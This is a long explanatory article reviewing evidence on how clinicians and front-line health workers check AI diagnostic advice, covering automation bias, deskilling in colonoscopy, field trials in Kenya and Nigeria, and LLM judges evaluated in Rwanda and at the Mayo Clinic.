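A heart-sound classifier gives a one-word answer, whereas a language model can produce an argument for its diagnosis. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how well physicians diagnose when the model's advice is wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half were given the model's unaltered advice, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

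Physicians given unaltered advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given flawed advice. The flawed advice also made their leading diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases rather than 90.5%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, physicians given flawed advice still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. They rejected much of the bad advice, but it led them to miss the diagnosis in more than a quarter of those cases.

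According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model. The averages therefore understate the effect on those who read the wrong advice.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial therefore does not show that training physicians about AI is useless. It also had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have with none.

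Physicians can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on complex cases and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why physicians failed to benefit. Inexperience may have contributed, since many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). Physicians can't improve on a more accurate system unless they can recognise when it is right.

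### Novices and experts as checkers

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that expertise does help. Sánchez describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below applies the filter formula to the results, assuming an AI that is right 95% of the time. It shows how large the loss from a wrong acceptance must be, as a multiple of the gain from a right one, for review to be worthwhile.

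| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19.5 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 7.4 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, so a hospital that watched them work with a good system would see little reason to prefer the experts. They differed when the AI was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were so easily misled by wrong suggestions that *a* and *b* were practically equal, and their review would add nothing. These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong and no patient depended on the ratings.

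Reviewers may also stop looking where the AI shows them nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The experts in *EduPanel* likewise caught a smaller share of the planted false negatives (40%) than of the false positives (51%). An omission is harder to notice than a wrong statement because the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

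Xu and colleagues' skin study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compares people with very different amounts of training. The lay people tried to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in 12 images, ten of which the AI classified correctly. When a language model explained the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 13 percentage points if the answer was right and fell by 21 points if it was wrong. The net gain was about 8 points. If they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, there would have been no gain.

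The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in a photograph from hundreds of possibilities, with advice from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. But without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

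Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied more on the AI. This comparison is fairer, but one of its measures is flawed. It counts participants as deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. A student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise those few conditions would count as deferential too.

The physicians resisted bad advice but were also reluctant to use good advice. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases and one of their top three choices was right in about 60%, both well below the AI's own 79%. They did better than they would have unaided, but much worse than if they had copied the AI's answer. Reviewers like these are worth having only where the harm from wrong advice far exceeds the benefit of right advice.

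### Losing the skill to check

Using AI may also weaken the knowledge that reviewers need to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. To catch a polyp that the AI misses, the endoscopist has to be able to find it without a mark.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before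 AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, this fell to 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI.

The decline is statistically significant and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The endoscopists may have missed mainly smaller or less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to be sure.

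A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced it. The extra workload could have reduced detection. The real increase was probably larger, since the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced. In a reply to letters about the study, three of its authors say it generates hypotheses that randomised trials should now test.

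A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, instead of waiting for laboratory results to identify adenomas.

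| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that endoscopists became less likely to find a growth. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are inconsistent with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but compatible with a smaller one. The apparent improvement among inexperienced endoscopists almost entirely disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between individuals. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

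Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once people return to working unaided. This eases the worry about permanent damage more than the worry about oversight, because a reviewer who checks AI every day is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists.

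Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not. Over three years, gains from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by AI. These studies make a temporary loss plausible but do not establish it.

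van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that some loss of practice may be acceptable. If AI reliably finds polyps, an endoscopist can spend more attention on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. That practice has a cost if the AI works. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 when they used it. Simulations or recordings of past cases would avoid that cost.

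### Never acquiring the skill

Endoscopists who train with AI from the beginning may never develop the skill that experienced endoscopists stand to lose. This is the mechanism behind Gan's prediction that automation will eventually reduce the supply of competent reviewers. In a letter published alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on.

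There is little direct evidence on trainees, and not all of it supports this worry. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result. The Norwegian trial can't settle the question either, because even its inexperienced endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. AI improved their detection while it was on, but they apparently learned little from it that lasted.

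Clinical skills also disappear for reasons other than AI. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on listening to the heart and lungs with a stethoscope, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) note that this skill was declining before AI-assisted stethoscopes existed, as hospitals came to rely on X-rays and ultrasound. They fear that clinicians will now defer to the software and never learn to interpret the sounds themselves. They suggest that clinicians use the software as a teacher, comparing what they hear with what it reports.

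This could work well for a clinical officer in a rural clinic who has no senior colleague to teach her. She could write down whether she hears a murmur, see the software's answer and listen again if it differs from hers. But this could teach her to agree with the software even when it is wrong. To learn where the software fails, she also needs to practise on recordings with a diagnosis established by ultrasound or a specialist, including some that the software gets wrong.

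## Field trials with front-line health workers as the check on AI advice

Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria have tested letting front-line health workers judge a language model's advice with no physician in between. The health worker sees the patient and writes a plan, the model comments on it, and the health worker decides what to change.

Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record. Each time a clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends her notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the response as a traffic light. Green means no concern. Yellow is a bell that she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues, though she can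 leave her plan unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI alert worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert helped because Njeri went back to the patient. A clinical officer might also have cleared it by adding "heart sounds normal" to the record without listening to his heart.

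### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, notes by clinicians with AI Consult contained 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in the choice of tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

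The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two rated the same visit, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement doesn't favour either group, but it shows how uncertain judgments from notes are. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

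The alerts had little effect by themselves. At first, clinicians who saw them left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians whose alerts were logged but hidden. Penda's managers then coached the staff and told each clinician how often she left alerts in red and how she ranked among her peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which was not statistically significant, to 13%.

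Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so it had good reason to push clinicians to act on them. Ignored or unseen alerts can be fatal. In the early weeks, when clinicians could not reliably see the alerts, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had issued several red ones. But a manager who ranks clinicians by unresolved alerts counts every refusal as a failure, even when the advice was wrong. This rewards clinicians for agreeing with the software they are supposed to check.

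### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had treatment failure. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

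Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted result favours AI while the raw result does not, presumably because the groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which restates the adjusted odds ratio, although the AI group had eight more failures. The trial's estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

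The same six physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The University of Birmingham based its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, on these ratings.

However, the researchers found little change when they counted specific actions. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the other group received antibiotics. Clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with AI and 5.5% without it. They referred similar shares of young children to a nutritionist in both groups. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost.

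### How clinical officers responded to red alerts

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But they judged the clinical officer's response justified in only 284 cases. A chart in Agweyu and colleagues' paper shows how the unjustified decisions arose.

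| What the clinical officer did with the advice | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Automation bias explains very few of these failures. In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinical officer followed the AI's advice only partly or not at all. Only 67 of the outputs that clinical officers partly followed or rejected were neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of those 701 decisions involved safe advice that the officer had not fully used.

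Clinical officers rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. They rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe outputs, a catch rate of 40%, and 206 of the 918 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 22%. With so few unsafe outputs, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. The officers rejected about 12 safe outputs for each unsafe one. By the filter formula, their review is therefore better than automatic acceptance only if accepting an unsafe output does more than about 12 times as much harm as accepting a safe one does good.

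Rejecting so much good advice is also a failure of review, and it may be one reason the trial found no clear benefit. But some of the decisions may have been better than they appeared in the records. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and the clinical officer may not have written that down. An output could also contain several suggestions, so an officer who skipped only a minor one would count as partly following it. Still, the physicians considered 85% of the partial responses unjustified, which suggests they thought the missing parts mattered.

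### Harmful advice and unchanged plans

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinical officer clicked a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinical officers had used this version. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of them (58%). The panel also found safety concerns in the clinical officers' initial notes for 547 visits, but the officers reduced the risk after consulting the tool in only 118 of those (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

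This comparison is misleading because clinical officers could follow much of the harmful advice by doing nothing. The researchers later audited the cases that the panel had rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinical officer had already chosen. Following good advice usually required a change of plan, and in 62% of visits the tool led to no change. The figures therefore show mainly that clinical officers tended to keep their plans, not that they preferred bad advice. Endorsing a wrong plan is still dangerous, since it gives the clinician another reason not to reconsider it.

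The review found no patients injured by the harmful advice. Local staff could easily spot some of the model's mistakes. In one note, the model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", when the clinical officer meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is not unusual at Nairobi's altitude. A specialist in a coastal city might have missed the second mistake.

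### Comparing plans with those of on-site physicians

The Kenyan panels had to judge care from records and phone calls. In a study in Kano, Nigeria, physicians examined the same patients as the health workers. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics between January and May 2025. One of 21 community health extension workers saw each patient first, wrote a plan, and then wrote a revised plan after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The physician then rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one was written after the model's comments.

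The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and the tests they ordered for 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error by the model in only 0.5%. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them. In a final survey, 56% of the health workers agreed that the model's advice had contained errors.

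The on-site physicians were much less impressed. They found errors in about 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Slightly fewer patients lacked a medicine they needed in the revised plans, but tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

### Choosing which advice to follow

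Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether health workers could tell good advice from bad. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's ("helpful" in the table below), 35% would have moved it further away ("unhelpful"), and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed 34% of all recommendations.

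| Type of recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were barely more likely to follow helpful recommendations than unhelpful ones, but this comparison understates their judgment because the two groups contained different kinds of recommendation. More than a third of the helpful ones concerned the patient's history or examination, and health workers seldom followed recommendations of that kind, whether helpful or not. If the helpful recommendations had the same mix of types as the unhelpful ones, health workers would have followed about 44% of them. They were reasonably good at judging recommendations about prescriptions and what to tell patients, but poor at judging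 those about tests.

Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to classify the recommendations and decide whether health workers had followed them. Random mistakes in that classification would make the two percentages look closer than they were. The laboratory results show that agreement with the physician is also an imperfect standard.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
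| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Of these, tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Of these, tested by the on-site physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Needless tests in the original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Needless tests in the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Needless tests by the on-site physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

After the model's comments, health workers would have tested 20 of the 79 anaemia cases instead of 19, but they would also have ordered 14 more needless tests. A test counts as needless if the patient had a negative result or no relevant symptoms, which nobody could know for certain in advance. The physicians used tests more efficiently, ordering less than half as many needless ones, but they would have tested only 16 of the cases, so they too would have missed most of the anaemia.

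The revised plans lost one malaria case because a health worker misunderstood the model's advice. The model had recommended confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. No filter formula accounts for a health worker who accepts sound advice but mistakenly does the opposite.

### Why notes can improve more than care

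Three academic physicians also rated plans from the Kano study, using only the written record. Two of them reviewed each of 59 patients. The researchers had selected these patients mainly because the on-site physician had found serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The table compares the academic physicians' ratings with those of the on-site physicians for the same patients. The last row is the share of ratings in which the physician judged the revised plan less harmful, minus the share in which the physician judged the original less harmful.

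| Same 59 patients | Academic physicians, from notes | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's comments (95% interval) | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to +6) |
| Net preference for the revised plan (95% interval) | +25 points (+12 to +38) | −7 points (−30 to +16) |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement, but those who had examined the patients did not. The two groups also agreed barely more often than they would by chance on which plans could cause short-term harm.

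A reviewer reads the same note as the model that commented on it. If the health worker never asked how long a cough had lasted, the note can't tell either of them, but both can assess whether the diagnosis fits what she wrote. Advice that makes a note more complete and consistent can therefore earn a better rating without bringing the plan closer to what the patient needs. But missing information explains only part of the problem in Kano. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its recommendations on tests improved, but it still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient.

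The results from Korom and colleagues fit this explanation. The largest drop in errors was in history-taking, which depends heavily on what the clinician writes down. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and about 20% when language models did. The language models were rating changes that a language model had prompted. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger reduction may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

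Notes can also change without any change in care. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. Some Penda clinicians used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, a habit that managers tried to stop. A line such as "return if the fever persists" improves a plan on paper even if nobody says it to the child's mother. A nurse may also check a child for dehydration but not record it, and a reviewer will then count an error. If an alert prompts her to write it down, the reviewer no longer counts an error, although the child gets the same examination.

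Reviewers may also disagree about which improvements matter. Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the 59 cases and concluded that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure explained much of the disagreement. One sample reply in their paper concerns a patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, for whom the health worker had planned to prescribe naproxen. The model recommends measuring the pressure again and treating it before starting naproxen, which can raise it further. A physician who had met such a patient might expect her not to keep taking daily tablets, or might give priority to the pain that brought her in, even though the advice looks like an obvious improvement on paper.

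The academic physicians could still be right. They had four years of postgraduate training, and high blood pressure can cause a stroke many years later. The 59 cases can't show which group judged better, but they show that a favourable review of notes is weak evidence of better care. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026). In that Lagos study, clinicians preferred written answers that health workers had prepared with ChatGPT-3.5, but nobody examined a patient.

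### When notes are the only evidence

In places with very few physicians, such as much of sub-Saharan Africa, the only expert check available may be a physician reading notes from a distance. Suppose a physician who covers three rural clinics starts receiving notes that health workers have revised with AI. The notes are fuller and more consistent than before, and she could easily mistake this for an improvement in care.

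She could also lose a useful warning sign. In Agweyu and colleagues' safety study, physicians found a safety concern in 14% of high-quality initial notes, 35% of acceptable ones and 63% of those they called totally inadequate. A poor note was a good reason to look more closely at the patient's care. If software brings every note up to the same standard, a dangerous plan may no longer stand out. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

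The remedy is to collect some evidence that doesn't depend on the note. The physician could examine a few randomly chosen patients on her visits and compare her plan with the health worker's. Errors were so common in Kano that even a small sample would be informative. If 64% of plans contain an error, 50 patients would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 13 percentage points. The clinic could also keep each health worker's original plan next to the revised one, as the researchers did in Kano, so that the physician can see what the AI changed. Laboratory tests of the kind used there cost about 50 US cents each and could show whether health workers are missing common conditions.

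Phone calls to patients also help, but they measure satisfaction as well as health. Korom and colleagues found that 8% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Presumably some patients wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one, even though they didn't need it.

### Later benefits and rare harms

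Agweyu and colleagues argue that better notes and plans may eventually improve health, and that 14 days may be too short to see it. This is plausible, since a clear note helps the next clinician and treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years. But the trial's results give no reason to expect fewer strokes later. Clinical officers with AI diagnosed new high blood pressure in 132 adults and started treatment in 23 of them, while those without AI diagnosed it in 153 and started treatment in 36. These differences are within the range of chance.

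The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a note. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The results therefore make a large short-term benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

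The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other were hospitalized or died, and the reviewers attributed none of these outcomes to the AI. Finding no such case among about 4,700 patients is still compatible with a true rate of one in 1,600, which would mean about 250 serious events across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The true number may well be zero, but a clinic network would need continuing surveillance to find out.

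Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o and would probably give better advice. But in Kenya the physicians already considered 92% of the red-alert outputs safe and appropriate, so much of the potential benefit was lost after the advice reached the clinical officer. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that the tool could help more in clinics with lower standards of care than Penda, which has regular audits, peer review and feedback for staff. Such clinics have more errors to prevent, but they often lack the tests and drugs needed to follow the advice, and may have nobody to coach a clinical officer who ignores it.

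## Using another model as the checker

When people can't check everything an AI system produces, a second model can check some of it. A checking model judges another model's output or actions. If it is a large language model (LLM) that scores written answers, researchers call it an LLM judge.

In the rural clinic, a checking model might receive the nurse's notes, the draft care plan and the national treatment guideline. Its instructions would list criteria, such as "the dose is within the guideline's range for the patient's weight". For each criterion, it would return a yes-or-no verdict or a score, usually with a short reason. The clinic also has to decide what happens to a plan that fails. The software could return it to the drafting model for another attempt, hold it for the physician, or only record the failure.

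How much harm a checking model's mistakes can do depends on how the clinic uses its verdicts. If the clinic uses the model only to score plans, to compare two AI systems or follow one over time, random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of plans, although a consistent bias does not. If the model approves or blocks plans with no person involved, every mistake takes effect immediately. If it screens plans for a human reviewer, she loses some time to false alarms and never sees the errors the model misses.

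### Five models and six clinicians in Rwanda

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 clinical questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers. Five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six general practitioners from a district hospital then rated all six answers to each of 524 questions. They worked in two groups of three, where two clinicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and then discussed any scores more than a point apart, with the third as supervisor.

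In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) gave five other models the same answers to score. Each model received the full criteria, four examples scored by people and an instruction not to favour long answers. The researchers called a model equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if they were at least 95% sure that its average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average.

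| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent, of 11 | Overall tendency | Change in its gap from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Close to clinicians | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Very lenient | +0.10 (uncertain) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | −0.13 |

The paper's discussion gives GPT-5's count as one instead of two. Either way, no model matched the clinicians on even half the criteria.

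Williams and colleagues also combined the models' scores into an LLM jury. A simple average of all five models' scores matched the clinicians on only one criterion. The best jury, which weighted Claude at 45%, Gemini at 38% and MedGemma at 16%, matched them on five criteria. However, the researchers chose these weights to fit the same clinicians' scores they used to test the jury, so it might do less well on new answers.

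A model judge can match clinicians' average score without finding the bad answers. Suppose clinicians give 90 answers a 5 and ten dangerous ones a 2, for an average of 4.7. A model that gives 70 answers a 5 and 30 a 4, chosen at random, has the same average but has identified none of the dangerous ones. A model that is always half a point too harsh would fail the test for equivalence, but a clinic could correct for that by lowering its pass mark.

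Agreement on individual answers was low in the Rwandan study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The models agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians they were meant to stand in for, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Agreement between clinicians may have been low partly because most answers scored 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree about.

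The models failed most clearly at detecting demographic bias, for example by age, gender or wealth. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, although the local clinicians found bias in some answers. Such scores could falsely reassure a health ministry that has no other check. The models did not fail in this way when judging whether answers suited local conditions, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda probably isn't the whole explanation.

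Most of the models also favoured long answers, despite the instruction. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.4 with Gemini and 2.6 with Claude, compared with 1.2 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians. A ministry that used Gemini to choose between drafting models might therefore pick the wordiest one, which would be a poor fit for a nurse with a full waiting room.

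The clinicians favoured answers written by people over those written by language models, with 2.65 times the odds of a higher score. This figure must be adjusted, because Rutunda and colleagues report that the same clinicians rated the models' answers above local clinicians' answers on every criterion. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the right answer, but their study had no independent standard to check this.

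Four of the five judges gave ratings further from the clinicians' when the questions and answers were in Kinyarwanda rather than English, though for Gemini the difference could be due to chance. GPT-OSS's ratings were closer to the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda, and the juries' results hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the clinicians rated different questions in the two languages, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda.

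The main argument for LLM judges is that they are cheap. Claude, the most expensive of the five, cost about $0.12 per answer, while each clinician's rating cost $9.17. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each asked one question per working day, human checking would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the study's fee. Using Claude to check the same 15 million or so answers would cost about $1.8 million. That is still more than 25 times the cost of generating the answers, which was less than half a cent each.

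All five judge models date from 2025, and Williams and colleagues gave them simple instructions without Rwandan treatment guidelines. Newer models or fuller instructions might do better. For now, the researchers consider juries suitable for tasks where imprecision is acceptable, such as ruling out grossly unsuitable models, and think it is too early to do without human experts.

### Why other studies found closer agreement

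HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI published in 2025, produced a much better result. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that OpenAI examined. Each criterion was specific, and the model only had to decide whether an answer met it. A criterion for one conversation might require the answer to name the right medicine and its dose. The Rwandan judges had to rate "alignment with medical consensus" from 1 to 5, so they had to work out what a good answer would contain and how serious each shortcoming was.

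In HealthBench, physicians had done most of that work in advance by writing the criteria. Writing criteria in advance is practical for a fixed set of test questions that developers will use many times, but it doesn't help with a new patient, because no physician has yet decided what her care plan should contain.

A study at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, used rules that apply to new cases. The study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about preparation and recovery. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and settled their disagreements, with a third physician if necessary.

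The judge followed the same decision tree as the physicians. It first decided whether the question was within the assistant's remit. If it was, the judge decided whether the answer was accurate, safe and complete; otherwise, it decided whether the assistant had properly declined or redirected the question. It also received approved clinical guidance relevant to the question. The researchers refined its instructions on 132 questions written by physicians, then left them unchanged for the test on real patients.

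The judge and the physicians chose the same one of four categories in 93.1% of exchanges. Their agreement scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: response correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: response incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |
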